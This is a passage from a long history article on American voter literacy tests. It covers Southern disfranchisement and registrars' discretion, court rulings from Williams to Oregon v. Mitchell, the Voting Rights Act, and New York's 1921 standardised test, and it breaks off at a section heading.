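| Georgia, 1908 | Read and write any paragraph of the state or federal constitution | War service, descent from a soldier, "good character", or property |
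| Oklahoma, 1910 | Read and write any section | Grandfather clause with no end date |

Arkansas, Florida, Tennessee and Texas never adopted a literacy test and relied mainly on poll taxes. Where the exemptions had a closing date, men who registered in time stayed on the voter rolls, while later applicants had to meet the permanent rules.

The president of Alabama's convention said its purpose was "to establish white supremacy in this State", within the limits of the federal constitution. For about a year, the state's registrars could register for life any man of "good character" who understood "the duties and obligations of citizenship". This test required no reading, and its questions had no fixed answers. Booker T. Washington, the country's best-known Black educator, received a lifetime voting certificate from his home county, while registrars turned away men who had voted for thirty years.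 Alabama had about 181,000 eligible Black voters in 1900, but only 2,980 were registered in 1903.

Booker T. Washington accepted educational and property qualifications but pleaded with the convention delegates to apply them equally to both races. His proposal was much closer to what Mill wanted, but the delegates still added the exemptions.

North Carolina, Texas and Georgia made the changes through constitutional amendments that went to a popular vote. Gray and Jenkins (2024) argue that historians have concentrated on Democratic leaders and overlooked voters as a source of disfranchisement. Virginia made the change through a convention instead. Estimated Black turnout in presidential elections fell to zero in both North Carolina and Virginia by 1904.

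Oklahoma copied the idea after it became a state in 1907. Its 1910 amendment exempted from its literacy test anyone who had been entitled to vote on or before 1 January 1866 "under any form of government", anyone who had then lived in a foreign country, and all their descendants. The exemption therefore covered white immigrants too. In theory it could also have covered a Black man whose family had voted in Massachusetts before the Civil War, but hardly any former slave's family could have used it.

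### What happened in Louisiana

Louisiana kept voter lists by race, so it offers the clearest view of the sequence. It had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896, 5,320 in 1900 and 730 in 1910. Pildes also gives estimates by the historian J. Morgan Kousser of the share of adult men registered on 1 January of each year:

| Year | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | 96.3% | 93.0% |
| 1897 | 103.2% | 95.6% |
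| 1898 | 46.6% | 9.5% |
| 1902 | 58.9% | 2.9% |
| 1904 | 52.5% | 1.1% |

Histories often give the number of Black voters in 1904 as about 1,300, but Kousser's percentage implies a number nearer 1,500. The early figures are certainly too high, since they show 103 per cent of white men as registered. Pildes suggests that officials padded the lists to make ballot-box stuffing less visible.

Even allowing for that, most of the fall in Black registration came before the literacy test. Black registration dropped by 86 percentage points during 1897, under new registration laws, and the constitution that introduced the literacy test and grandfather clause followed in 1898. By 1902 Black registration had fallen by about another 7 points, while white registration had risen by 12. The constitution seems to have made the exclusion of Black voters permanent and allowed some white voters to register again.

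It did not let all of them back in. Pildes, drawing on Kousser, says the drafters typically came from the wealthiest landowning wing of the Democratic Party. They promised not to disfranchise any white man, but they wanted to take the vote from the poor white farmers who were backing the Populists, a party that challenged the Democrats in the 1890s and sometimes allied with Black Republicans. One history of Alabama's constitution concludes that it eventually disfranchised more white people than Black people.

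### How much the literacy test explains

Southern turnout in presidential elections was above 60 per cent until 1888. It was below 45 per cent in 1900 and averaged under 26 per cent from 1904 to 1948. Literacy tests arrived alongside poll taxes, new registration rules and the secret ballot, after two decades of fraud and killing, so it is hard to isolate how much the tests contributed to the decline.

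The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1949 that violence and fraud had driven Black people out of politics before 1890, and that the new laws and constitutions mostly confirmed the result. Kousser replied in 1974 that the laws themselves mattered a great deal. High Black turnout in the 1880s and 1890s supports his view, as does more recent statistical work.

Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. These counties usually had similar farms, labour markets and racial attitudes, but one state might adopt a poll tax or literacy test years before the other. Each additional law of either kind reduced turnout by 8 to 12 per cent in presidential elections, 10 to 15 per cent in elections for Congress and 20 to 22 per cent in elections for governor. Turnout showed no sign of falling in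 the affected counties before the laws passed. The effect disappeared when Naidu compared pairs of counties within the same state, which had the same laws.

This is good evidence against Key, because mobs and terror were unlikely to stop at a state line. It does less to rule out differences between officials, since a state with harsher laws may also have had harsher registrars. It also cannot separate the effects of the two laws, because states tended to adopt them at around the same time, and Naidu found that separate estimates for each were very unstable.

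Gray and Jenkins tried to separate the effects of these laws using elections for president and governor in every state from 1870 to 1970. In the South, a poll tax was associated with turnout about 18 percentage points lower, a lifetime voting ban on people with criminal convictions with turnout about 10 points lower, and a literacy test with turnout about 8 points lower. On those figures, turnout in a Southern state would fall from 60 per cent to about 34 per cent if it adopted both a poll tax and a literacy test. Outside the South, literacy tests had no measurable effect on turnout. Gray and Jenkins warn that their results show associations rather than proven causes, because states did not adopt these laws at random.

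Their evidence conflicts on whom the Southern literacy tests excluded. Comparing states, they found no larger effect where more of the population was Black, perhaps because the poll tax had already removed most Black voters and left poor white voters for the literacy test to exclude. Comparing counties, they found the effect almost entirely where many Black people lived. A man usually had to pay the tax before he could take the test, so both laws might have excluded the same man, and the statistics would attribute his exclusion to whichever law came first.

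Neither study measures the white primary, which worked differently. A primary is an election in which a party chooses its candidates, and Southern Democrats admitted only white voters to theirs. Once the other laws had crippled the Republicans and Populists, the Democratic candidate nearly always won, so a Black man who passed the literacy test and paid his tax could still vote only after the primary had in effect decided the winner. The white primary therefore did more to shut out Black men who were still registered than to cause the first collapse in registration. Violence came before the laws and made them possible. In 1873 white attackers killed at least 105 Black men who had surrendered at the courthouse in Colfax, Louisiana, and campaigns of this kind helped the Democrats win control of the legislatures that called the conventions.

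The people who controlled the voting requirements also profited from them. Land prices rose, and Naidu calculates that disfranchisement cost Black workers the equivalent of at least 15 per cent of their annual income, while landowners gained about 12 per cent. He also estimates that each new law reduced the number of teachers per Black child by between 10 and 23 per cent, with no significant change for white children. In the 1860s, opponents of literacy tests in Congress had predicted this effect on schools. A literacy test that lowers the literacy of the people it excludes will continue to seem justified.

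### Why the courts did little

Henry Williams, who had been sentenced to death for murder, brought the first challenge to reach the Supreme Court. An all-white grand jury in Washington County, Mississippi, had indicted him in 1896, and an all-white jury had convicted him. Only qualified voters could serve on juries. His lawyer, Cornelius Jones, argued that the understanding clause let officials reject whomever they chose, and that they had used it to keep Black men off the voter rolls and therefore off juries.

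The Court rejected the appeal unanimously in 1898. It held that Mississippi's laws did not discriminate on their face and applied to "weak and vicious" men of both races. The Court was willing in principle to consider how officials applied neutrally worded laws. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), it had struck down San Francisco's laundry rules because officials refused permits to some 200 Chinese owners and granted them to all but one of the others. But Jones had supplied sworn statements that officials abused their discretion, without explaining how or against whom. The Court concluded that Williams had not shown that officials administered the laws unfairly, "only that evil was possible under them".

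Mississippi's registration figures for 1892 would have strengthened his case. But because the state had several neutral requirements, it could have answered that most of the men missing from the rolls had failed to pay their taxes. Pildes notes that the ruling worried supporters of disfranchisement because it implied that someone with better evidence might win.

Jackson Giles was a literate Black man who worked as a janitor at the federal courthouse in Montgomery, Alabama, and had voted in the city from 1871 to 1901. When the registrars refused to register him under the "good character" rule, he sued on behalf of himself and more than 5,000 others. Booker T. Washington, who publicly advised Black Southerners to avoid political agitation, secretly chose and paid the lawyer.

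Giles lost by six votes to three in 1903. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave two reasons in his opinion (excerpted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *American Constitutionalism*). Giles said the whole registration scheme was a fraud on the constitution. Holmes asked how, if that was true, the Court could join in the fraud by "adding another voter to its fraudulent lists". Holmes also thought an order would achieve nothing. If the white population of Alabama was determined to stop Black people voting, he wrote, "a name on a piece of paper will not defeat them", and the Court was not prepared to supervise elections there. Giles would have to seek help from the state or Congress.

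Together, the two rulings were almost impossible to satisfy, because Williams lost for proving too little discrimination and Giles lost partly for alleging too much. Justice David Brewer, dissenting in Giles's case, thought that Giles was entitled to vote, that officials had wrongly refused him, and that he did not lose his rights because they had treated thousands of others the same way.

Giles then sued for damages, which Holmes had hinted might be possible. Alabama's Supreme Court used Holmes's reasoning to reject the claim. It held that if the registration rules were void, the registrars had no power to register anyone and so could not owe Giles anything for refusing, and that if the rules were valid, the registrars were immune. The US Supreme Court let the ruling stand in 1904.

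Congress did not help either. Between 1869 and 1900 the House of Representatives set aside more than thirty Southern election results because of fraud, violence or intimidation, but in the later 1890s it stopped acting on complaints about the new constitutions. When Alexander Dantzler, who had lost a South Carolina seat in 1902, argued that his state had unlawfully disfranchised thousands of Black voters, the House passed the question back to the courts. The Fourteenth Amendment also allowed Congress to reduce the representation of a state that denied men the vote, but Congress never did so. Williams's lawyer had complained that Mississippi still had all seven of its congressmen.

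### What *Guinn v. United States* changed

The Supreme Court struck down part of the system in 1915. Two Oklahoma election officers, Frank Guinn and J. J. Beal, had stopped Black men from voting in 1910. The State Historical Society of Iowa's *Transcribed Excerpts from Guinn v. United States, 1914* records that they had been convicted of conspiring to deprive citizens of the vote because of their race. Because the federal government was prosecuting, the Court did not have to face the question of who would enforce its order, as it had in the Alabama case. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, founded in 1909, argued in a supporting brief that if "careful phrasing" could defeat the amendment, its protections were "not worth the paper on which they are written", as quoted in *American Constitutionalism*.

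All eight justices who took part agreed that the grandfather clause was void. They could find no reason for choosing a date in 1866 except to restore the conditions that the Fifteenth Amendment had abolished. They also struck down Oklahoma's literacy test because it was so closely tied to the clause. The State Historical Society of Iowa transcription shows that the justices confirmed the states' general power over voting rights, and a literacy test without a grandfather clause remained lawful.

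The ruling came too late to affect most of the South. The exemptions in Louisiana, North Carolina, Alabama and Virginia had already closed, and the white men who had used them were on the rolls. Striking down an exemption also did not help people who still had to pass the test. Pildes judges that the main practical effect was to disfranchise more white voters rather than to enfranchise Black ones.

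Oklahoma replaced its clause within a year. Anyone who had voted in 1914, under the unlawful rules, stayed on the register automatically. Almost everyone else who was qualified had to register between 30 April and 11 May 1916 or lose the vote for life. The Supreme Court struck down the replacement law in 1939.

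## How registrars applied the Southern tests, and how the tests were ended

After 1915, Southern states could no longer use a grandfather clause to exempt white men from a test, but they could still leave the test to local registrars. The registrar decided whom to examine, what to ask and which answers to accept. Most registrars examined people aloud and kept no record, so the best evidence comes from the few who kept records and from the lawsuits of the 1960s.

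### Five names in a Virginia precinct

Virginia's constitution of 1902 required applicants to answer under oath any question about their qualifications, and registrars to keep the questions and answers. The Library of Virginia found one set among the voter records of Charles City County. In 1920, the registrar for the Harrison precinct asked each Black applicant to name five officials, and the list varied from person to person. Some applicants had to name the president or the governor, while others had to name the county treasurer, the commissioner of revenue or the US secretary of the navy. The registrar also asked for an applicant's representative in the state legislature, although every Virginian had two, one in each house.

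Cora Cottman, who applied soon after women won the vote, named all five officials she was asked about and joined the register on 2 October. Someone who followed local government could therefore pass. But the library found no similar questions in the same precinct's records of white voters. Either the registrar did not ask white applicants such questions, or he failed to keep the record that the constitution required. These records cover one precinct, and other Virginia registrars may have behaved differently.

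### Louisiana revives a forgotten test

The fullest evidence comes from Louisiana. In 1921 the state adopted an understanding clause like Mississippi's, which required applicants to give a "reasonable interpretation" of any section of the state or federal constitution. Delegates to its 1898 convention had rejected the idea. One of them, the lawyer Thomas Kernan, wrote that it would always be unsafe to trust registration officers with "such absolute power".

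For more than thirty years, registrars hardly used the clause, because the white primary already kept Black voters out of the only election that mattered. The Supreme Court ended white primaries in 1944, and by March 1956 the Black share of Louisiana's registered voters had risen from 0.2 per cent to about 15 per cent. After the Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, the legislature responded by creating what became known as the Segregation Committee. As the Court later described it, the committee worked with the Citizens' Councils, private segregationist groups, to give registrars compulsory instruction in keeping white voters in control.

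Registrars then began to use the test in at least 21 of the state's 64 parishes (counties). Judge Wisdom (1963) described what happened, writing for a panel of three federal judges in *United States of America v. State of Louisiana*. In almost all of these parishes, a mass purge of Black voters or a general renewal of the rolls accompanied the test. Council members challenged Black voters over defects in their original registration. White voters had registered under the same procedures, with the same defects, but hardly any were removed. In Ouachita Parish, the Council challenged all 5,782 registered Black voters, and officials removed all but 595.

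Most of the people purged had to pass the interpretation test to register again. White voters who stayed on the rolls never took it, so the purge had much the same effect as a grandfather clause, without a written exemption.

### Choosing the passage and judging the answer

Louisiana's constitution had 443 sections, compared with 56 in the federal one, and the printed text filled 600 pages. Some registrars used the same favourite sections for everyone, and some opened the book at random. Others used sets of cards from the Segregation Committee or the Citizens' Council. In Plaquemines Parish, the district attorney, Leander Perez, supplied the cards and the answers.

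White applicants were more likely to get sections they could explain with a stock phrase such as "freedom of religion". Registrars gave Black applicants sections on the size of juries in different criminal trials, the assessment of property for tax, or the issue of nine million dollars of bonds for the sewers of New Orleans. The written records that survived show how differently registrars marked the answers:

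| Section | Applicant's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A section of Louisiana's bill of rights | "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" | White applicant, accepted |
| Railway rolling stock whose owners live outside the state: tax of up to forty mills on the dollar | If the owner does not live in the state, the tax on his rolling stock cannot exceed forty mills | Black applicant, rejected |
| The right to assemble peaceably | A person may join any group or club he likes, within the law | Black applicant, rejected |
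| Searches and seizures | Nobody can enter a house and take things without a warrant saying what to look for | Black applicant, rejected |

All three rejected answers are reasonable, and the one on rolling stock nearly repeats the text. One rejected applicant said the registrar had agreed with the answer, but "it wasn't like she wanted me to say it". Many white applicants, by contrast, saw cards with sample answers, and one signed the sample card by mistake. In one parish, whenever the registrar reworded the model answer, the wording of almost every applicant's answer changed too.

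The test wrongly rejected some applicants and wrongly passed others. In East Feliciana Parish, the registrar failed eight Black schoolteachers and passed eight white people who could not read. Louisiana had 37,365 illiterate voters on its rolls in November 1962, so it could hardly claim that the test protected elections from them.

Officials disagreed about what the rule required. Registrars in three parishes thought that an applicant had to be able to interpret the constitution but did not have to demonstrate it. The State Board of Registration had required every applicant to give a demonstration, but it told registrars to stop asking for one after the federal government sued. In April 1963 the registrar of Webster Parish was still giving the test to some applicants because, she said, "it's still on the books".

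The state argued that applicants could appeal to the courts. The judges found that this was not an effective remedy, and it is hard to see how it could have been, since the state admitted that the law set registrars no definite standard and an oral test usually left a court nothing to review. Registrars also had reason to please white politicians. Outside New Orleans, the parish government appointed them, and the State Board could dismiss them at will.

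Wisdom thought the problem would have remained even with honest registrars. A registrar had grown up under segregation and had to live among his neighbours, so he could mark answers unfairly without meaning to. Whether someone "understands" a passage also depends partly on what the listener counts as understanding.

### The thirty-question sheet

A sheet of thirty puzzles often circulates online as the Louisiana literacy test. It allows ten minutes and no mistakes, and includes ambiguous instructions such as drawing a line around "the number or letter of this sentence". The Civil Rights Movement Archive, a website run by veterans of the movement, displayed it as a test that officials may have used in Tangipahoa Parish in the summer of 1964. The archive later removed the sheet because it could not confirm that it was genuine, and said it was not representative of the tests in wide use.

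The sheet also differs from both tests in the federal case, which were the interpretation test and a set of multiple-choice cards that the state adopted in 1962. Tangipahoa is not among the 21 parishes where the government proved that registrars used the interpretation test. Someone may have used the sheet, but it is poor evidence of what most applicants faced.

### What the test did to registration

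The court record includes figures for every parish where the government proved that registrars used the interpretation test. These are the totals and four of the parishes:

| Parish | Black voters, March 1956 | Black voters, December 1960 | White voters, March 1956 | White voters, December 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red River | 1,512 | 27 | 3,575 | 3,429 |
| Ouachita | 5,782 | 729 | 24,184 | 24,789 |
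| Webster | 1,769 | 130 | 12,618 | 12,250 |
| Rapides | 3,160 | 3,073 | 26,293 | 30,362 |
| All 21 parishes | 25,361 | 10,256 | 161,069 | 162,427 |

Under the same state clause, Red River lost 98 per cent of its Black voters and Rapides lost 3 per cent. So much depended on local officials that an applicant could have learned very little about their chance of passing from the wording of the law alone.

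A low registration rate does not prove discrimination by itself. About 28 per cent of Black adults in the South were registered in 1958, against 60 per cent of white adults, and political scientists at the time attributed part of the gap to poverty and poor schooling. The sudden falls in Black registration in the late 1950s are better evidence, because poverty could not have removed nearly 90 per cent of Ouachita's Black voters from the rolls in under five years while white registration grew. *Statistics of Nonvoting* also treats a sudden, drastic drop as a sign of possible discrimination and gives Bienville and Ouachita as examples.

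Keele, Cubbison and White (2021), in *Suppressing Black Votes*, tried to measure the effect of the clause by comparing parishes that used it with parishes that did not. According to a summary of the study, PoliSciData's *Understanding Clause Cut Black Voter Registration by 30 Percentage Points*, they used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in registration between 1950 and 1960 across the two groups. To check that the groups were comparable, they looked at whether registration had followed similar trends in both from 1940 to 1950.

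The study found that Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points where registrars used the clause, with little effect on white registration. Democracy Docket, a partisan voting-rights site, puts the effect on white registration at 2.5 per cent in its account of the study, *How Louisiana Disenfranchised Black Voters for Over a Century*.

The raw fall in the court's figures is smaller. As a share of the adult population of 1960, Black registration in the 21 parishes fell 14 points, from about 24 per cent to just under 10 per cent. The study's estimate is probably larger because it also counts the growth these parishes missed while Black registration rose slowly elsewhere.

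The comparison has two weaknesses. The parishes that used the clause had larger Black populations, so white officials there may have resisted Black voters more fiercely in other ways. Officials also usually purged the voter rolls when they introduced the test, so the estimate measures the combined effect of their decision to use the clause, including the purge, rather than the effect of the interpretation question alone.

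### Which tests the courts would accept

Federal courts had struck down a test of this kind years before the Louisiana case. In 1946, two years after the white primary ended, Alabama began to require applicants to "understand and explain" any article of the US Constitution. Three federal judges rejected the rule in *Davis v. Schnell* (1949). They noted that Supreme Court justices often disagreed about what the Constitution meant, so a board could reject anyone whose explanation it disliked. They also found that Alabama had adopted the rule to discriminate. The Supreme Court affirmed their decision without an opinion.

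The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a plain reading test in *Lassiter v. Northampton County Board of Elections* (1959). North Carolina required voters to be able to read and write any section of its constitution in English. Louise Lassiter, a Black woman from the county, refused to take the test and argued that the state had no right to impose it. Justice William O. Douglas accepted that people who cannot read may still vote intelligently, but held that a state could decide that "only those who are literate should exercise the franchise". The state had to apply the test equally and could not use it as "merely a device to make racial discrimination easy", which was how Douglas described Alabama's rule.

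Lassiter had challenged the requirement itself, so the Court did not examine how registrars applied it. Under the ruling, whether a literacy test was lawful depended largely on evidence about individual officials, which was difficult to collect.

It still makes sense to distinguish reading from understanding, because two people watching someone copy a sentence will usually agree on whether the copy is correct. But a dishonest official can abuse even a simple task. In Montgomery County, Alabama, the registrars turned the application form into what a federal judge called "a tricky examination or test". They rejected Black applicants for trivial slips and helped white applicants fill it in.

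On 8 March 1965 the Supreme Court upheld the ruling against Louisiana. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the interpretation requirement was "not a test, but a trap" and that registrars had rejected people with far more education than the registrars themselves had.

### Why suing was too slow

The Civil Rights Act of 1957 allowed the federal government to sue over voting discrimination, and the Civil Rights Act of 1960 let it sue a state as well as individual officials. The work was slow because government lawyers had to search registration records in each county, sometimes for thousands of hours, to find white applicants who had given worse answers than the Black applicants the registrar had rejected.

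States could also change the requirements faster than courts could rule on them. In 1962 a federal appeals court ordered the registrar of Forrest County, Mississippi, to give Black applicants the same help with their forms that white applicants received. The state legislature then banned help for all applicants and required them to fill in every blank "properly and responsively". White voters who had already received help stayed on the rolls.

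A Mississippi sheriff who collected the poll tax required first-time payers to see him in person, but he was rarely in either of his two offices. Nearly all the county's 5,099 white adults who owed the tax had already paid it, while none of its 6,483 Black adults had been able to.

The government's broadest case against Mississippi did not reach trial. Until 1954 the state had required applicants to pass either a reading test or an interpretation test. That year it began to require both, along with an understanding of the duties of citizenship. About 500,000 white voters were already registered, so the new rule fell mainly on about 475,000 unregistered Black adults. According to *United States v. State of Mississippi* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 1964), the government alleged in its complaint that the rule gave registrars "unlimited discretion".

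Two of the three judges dismissed the case in 1964. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *United States v. Mississippi* (1965), on the same day as the Louisiana ruling, but decided only that the government was entitled to a trial. The claims about how Mississippi's registrars behaved were still allegations, but nobody disputed that about 5 per cent of Black adults were registered, compared with 67 per cent of white adults.

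Even a successful lawsuit might change little. In Dallas County, Alabama, which includes Selma, four years of litigation raised the number of registered Black voters from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 Black adults. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 was meant to limit registrars' discretion in federal elections. It required written literacy tests and presumed that anyone who had finished six years of school was literate, but someone still had to sue a registrar who ignored these rules.

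### The formula of 1965

On 7 March 1965, the day before the Louisiana and Mississippi rulings, state troopers in Selma attacked people marching for the vote. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act that August. It suspended voting tests in any state or county that had a test in force on 1 November 1964, if fewer than half of its voting-age residents were registered on that date or fewer than half voted in that month's presidential election.

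The government did not have to prove that any registrar had cheated. The Act's definition of a test included reading, writing, interpretation, knowledge of any subject and good character, so a state could not avoid the Act by replacing one kind of test with another. The formula covered Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and Virginia, along with many counties in North Carolina. It did not cover Texas, which had low turnout but no literacy test.

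A state or county could resume using its test by proving to a court in Washington that it had not used a test to discriminate in the previous five years. Until then, it also needed federal approval for any change to its voting rules, a requirement meant to stop the kind of evasion that had followed the Forrest County order. The federal government could send its own examiners to register voters, and those it sent to Mississippi did not ask anyone to read or write.

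South Carolina objected that Congress had condemned whole states without a trial, and that the formula was arbitrary because it missed places where officials discriminated without a test. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966). Chief Justice Earl Warren reasoned that low turnout was an obvious sign of widespread disfranchisement, and that tests had long been a common way to cause it. He added that Congress could act where it had evidence of a problem without addressing every other form of discrimination at the same time. After nearly a century of resistance, he wrote, Congress could shift "the advantage of time and inertia" to the victims.

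An order from Congress to apply the tests fairly would not have been enough, as figures from Bienville Parish show. In 1960, 5,175 of the parish's 5,617 white adults were registered, compared with 25 of its 4,077 Black adults. A fair test for new applicants would have applied to at most 442 white people and 4,052 Black people. If half of each group had passed, about 96 per cent of white adults would have been registered but only 50 per cent of Black adults, even though the examiner had treated every applicant alike.

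Judges called this "freezing" the results of past discrimination. In the Louisiana case, they postponed the state's new multiple-choice test in the 21 parishes. Black residents who had been old enough to register under the old test would not have to take the new one unless the parish made all its voters register again. Making everyone register again would also have removed the unfairness, but Warren noted that Congress thought it too harsh on white people who had voted all their adult lives. Suspending the tests let people whom the tests had kept out register on the same terms as everyone else.

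### Registration after the Act

Black registration rose quickly. The US Commission on Civil Rights estimated that in Mississippi it rose from 6.7 per cent of adults before the Act to 59.8 per cent in 1967. *The Battle for an Undiluted Black Vote in Louisiana* (Halpin, 2022) reports that it doubled in that state, from 30.9 per cent in 1960 to 61.8 per cent in 1970. Democracy Docket reports that registration rose by 30 per cent in the parishes that had used the understanding clause, roughly reversing the clause's effect.

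Registration drives by civil rights groups also contributed to the increase, as did the federal examiners and oversight that the Act brought in. North Carolina allows a closer comparison, because the 50 per cent threshold brought some of its counties under the Act and left others out. *The Effect of the Voting Rights Act on Enfranchisement* (Fresh, 2016) used this difference to estimate that coverage raised Black registration by 14 to 19 percentage points and white registration by 10 to 13 points.

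The increase among white people has at least two possible explanations, which could both be true. *Black Empowerment and Whites' Counter-Mobilization* (Bernini, Facchini and colleagues, 2022) found that registration of both races rose more in covered counties with larger Black populations. As the title suggests, some white people may have registered in response to Black voters. But the Act also let white people who could not read register without a test, and Gray and Jenkins's findings suggest that Southern literacy tests had excluded many of them.

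### When the test is fair but the schools were not

Gaston County, North Carolina, had a better case for keeping its test than Bienville Parish would have had. It had made all its voters register again in 1962, so nobody was still on the rolls under earlier, easier rules, and the county said it had given everyone the same simple test. The Act suspended the test anyway because fewer than half of the county's adults had voted in 1964. The county sued to get the test back, and had to show that it had neither the purpose nor the effect of denying anyone the vote because of race.

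In *Gaston County v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled seven to one against the county. For decades the county had sent Black children to separate and inferior schools, so fewer of them would reach any given level of literacy. The Court reasoned that even a fairly administered test would therefore reject a larger share of them as adults. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that an impartial test "would serve only to perpetuate these inequities in a different form".

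A literacy test can disadvantage Black applicants even without biased marking or frozen rolls. Suppose that 95 per cent of white adults and 80 per cent of Black adults in a county can read, and that 1,000 of each take a perfectly accurate reading test. The examiner rejects 50 white people and 200 Black people. Every mark is correct, but a Black applicant is four times as likely to fail, and the government is requiring a skill that it failed to teach.

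The county replied that its schools had improved. Harlan answered that better schools would help today's children when they grew up, but not their parents. The county also argued that even its worst schools had taught enough for people to pass such an easy test. This objection is stronger, because a gap in schooling matters less when the standard is low. The Court still thought it reasonable to infer that worse schools had left more people unable to pass, and the county had the burden of proving otherwise.

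In 1937, 94 per cent of Mississippi's Black children of high school age were not in school. Those children were in their forties when Congress passed the Voting Rights Act. Many Black schools of the 1930s met in churches, old stores or tenant houses, and some teachers of the lower grades had between 75 and 150 pupils.

Under the Act, the Court had to decide whether a test had a discriminatory effect, and the county could not weigh that effect against the benefits of a more literate electorate. Defenders of literacy tests could still argue that being wronged as a child does not make an adult who cannot read any better informed, and the Court did not have to deny this.

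### The national ban

Gaston County had caused the inequality that its own test measured, but people who had attended bad schools could move to a state that had never segregated its own. In 1970 Congress suspended literacy tests throughout the country for five years. Arizona defended its test, and in *Oregon v. Mitchell*, decided that December, all nine justices upheld the ban for both state and federal elections. (The same case divided them over votes for eighteen-year-olds, which they allowed Congress to require only in federal elections.)

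The justices gave different reasons. Hugo Black relied on the long history of discriminatory tests and on evidence that tests also reduced minority voting outside the South. Harlan saw little evidence of specific abuses nationwide, but he thought Congress could conclude that literacy tests make discrimination too easy, whether or not the examiner is aware of it.

The Court did not overrule *Lassiter*, so a fairly applied reading test was still constitutional, but Congress had the power to forbid it. Congress made the ban permanent in 1975.

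## New York's standardised literacy test, 1921 to 1970

Congress's 1970 ban on literacy tests also ended New York's, which lacked many of the faults of the Southern tests. Professional educators wrote it, tried it out on schoolchildren and supplied a printed marking key. Schoolteachers rather than election officials gave it to applicants. It came closer to a modern standardised examination than any other American voting test, so its failings are harder to blame on dishonest officials.

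### The first Northern tests

Connecticut and Massachusetts had tested voters' reading since the 1850s, and both tests grew out of hostility to immigrants, especially Irish Catholics. Haynes (1898) writes in *Educational Qualifications for the Suffrage in the United States* that immigration peaked in 1854, the year Connecticut's lower house proposed requiring new voters to be able to read any article of the constitution or section of the state's laws. By the next year the Know-Nothings, an anti-immigrant movement also known as the American Party, controlled the legislature. They passed the amendment by 156 votes to 57 in one house and 17 to 2 in the other, and voters ratified it by 17,275 to 12,518.

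Massachusetts, where the movement was strongest, took longer to adopt a reading test. Its Know-Nothing legislature of 1855 voted one down and tried instead to deny the vote to immigrants who had lived in the country for less than twenty-one years. Haynes suspects that members feared a reading test would also disqualify some of their own native-born supporters. The residence plan failed the next year, and in 1857 the state began to require new voters to read the constitution in English and write their names. It exempted existing voters and men over sixty.

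Massachusetts later took great care to prevent cheating. Each applicant drew a slip of card from a revolving box that hid the slips from view, then read aloud the five lines of the constitution printed on it. Officials put the slip back and shook the box, so applicants could not prepare by memorising a passage. Haynes repeats stories of earlier applicants who looked at a page of Genesis and fluently recited the opening of the constitution as if reading it. The registration board had members from more than one party, so the parties could watch each other.

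Other states were less strict. Wyoming's constitution of 1889 required voters to be able to read it but did not specify a language. Foreign-language speakers voted unchallenged in all but two precincts until 1897, when the state's Supreme Court held, in a case about votes cast by Finnish immigrants, that voters had to be able to read the constitution in English. *Literacy and the Electorate* (Bromage, 1930) reports that Californians had only to sign a statement that they could read and write, and that Oregon officials had to test applicants only if another voter challenged them or the officials themselves suspected illiteracy.

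### The amendment of 1921

New York's Democrats, who won most immigrant votes, had defeated literacy tests at several constitutional conventions. At the 1915 convention Al Smith, a future governor, joked that hundreds of men in prison could write other people's names as well as their own. George Denman had made much the same joke about forgers in 1866.

The First World War and the rise of the Socialist Party weakened this opposition. The Socialist candidate for mayor of New York City won more than a fifth of the vote in 1917, with strong support from Jewish immigrants (Balestri, 2021, *The Fight to Read, Write, and Vote*). In 1920 the state assembly expelled five elected Socialists. Louis Martin, the Republican who had presided over their trial, introduced a literacy amendment the following January, and a legislature with large Republican majorities passed it in April.

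The amendment's supporters had different motives. The New York Times argued that a common language would make for better citizens and that learning English was an "easy remedy" for anyone the test excluded. Reform groups such as the Citizens Union wanted to weaken Tammany Hall, the Democratic organisation that dominated the city's politics. The Allied Patriotic Societies, which also supported the test, wanted to ban foreign languages from the city's streets. Max Kohler, a campaigner for immigrants' rights, replied that the amendment included no money for teaching English. He also thought New Yorkers could hardly go on condemning the South for keeping Black citizens from voting.

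The voters approved the amendment in November 1921 by 869,355 to 632,144. Every borough of New York City except the Bronx supported it.

The new rule applied only to people who became entitled to vote after 1 January 1922. Anyone already qualified was exempt for life, even if they had never voted. Unlike a Southern grandfather clause, this exemption did not depend on ancestry, and nobody who already had the vote lost it. But a man who could not read English and qualified in 1922 had to learn before he could vote, while his equally illiterate brother who had qualified a year earlier did not. Most young people born in New York had been to school there, so the burden fell mainly on newly naturalised immigrants.

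### Why educators rejected the constitution

Under the first version of the law, passed in 1922, election inspectors gave the test at the polls. An applicant read aloud a fifty-word extract from the state constitution and wrote out ten words that the inspector chose from it. People could avoid the test by getting a certificate of literacy from a school.

The state's education department set up a commission to design the certificate, chaired by Alfred Rejall, who supervised the teaching of immigrants. The commission studied the constitution's vocabulary and found that half the words were too hard for fourth-graders, who are about nine or ten. More than a quarter of the words were missing from a standard list of the 10,000 most common English words.

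The inspectors also had too much freedom. One could choose the ten easiest words and another the ten hardest, and each could decide what counted as legible writing. J. Cayce Morrison, a researcher on the commission, predicted that the test would either go unenforced or let election officials control large numbers of new voters. A person could also pronounce a legal sentence correctly without understanding it. Rejall said the inspectors' test required people to read "intelligibly", while the educators wanted them to read "intelligently".

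The commission designed a test with a short passage in everyday English, followed by questions that could each be answered in a few words. Its members drafted 1,326 passages on 93 subjects and chose 30. They tried these on just over 200 fourth-grade pupils in Troy, Albany, Schenectady and New York City, at schools in both immigrant and wealthy districts. They dropped any passage that fewer than 75 per cent of the children passed.

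New York's test improved on earlier practice. When Gladstone wanted to show in 1866 that James Clay's proposed arithmetic test was too hard, he could only ask how many MPs could do it. New York's educators had evidence of how hard their passages were, so they could give applicants in different towns passages of roughly similar difficulty.

The evidence was still thin. Even if every child took every passage, a passage that 75 per cent of all fourth-graders could pass might easily have been passed by anywhere from 69 to 81 per cent of a sample of 200. Children used to school tests were also a poor guide to how a factory worker would cope with one. And the trial measured only how hard the passages were, not whether people who passed understood politics better than people who failed.

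### "They are our friends"

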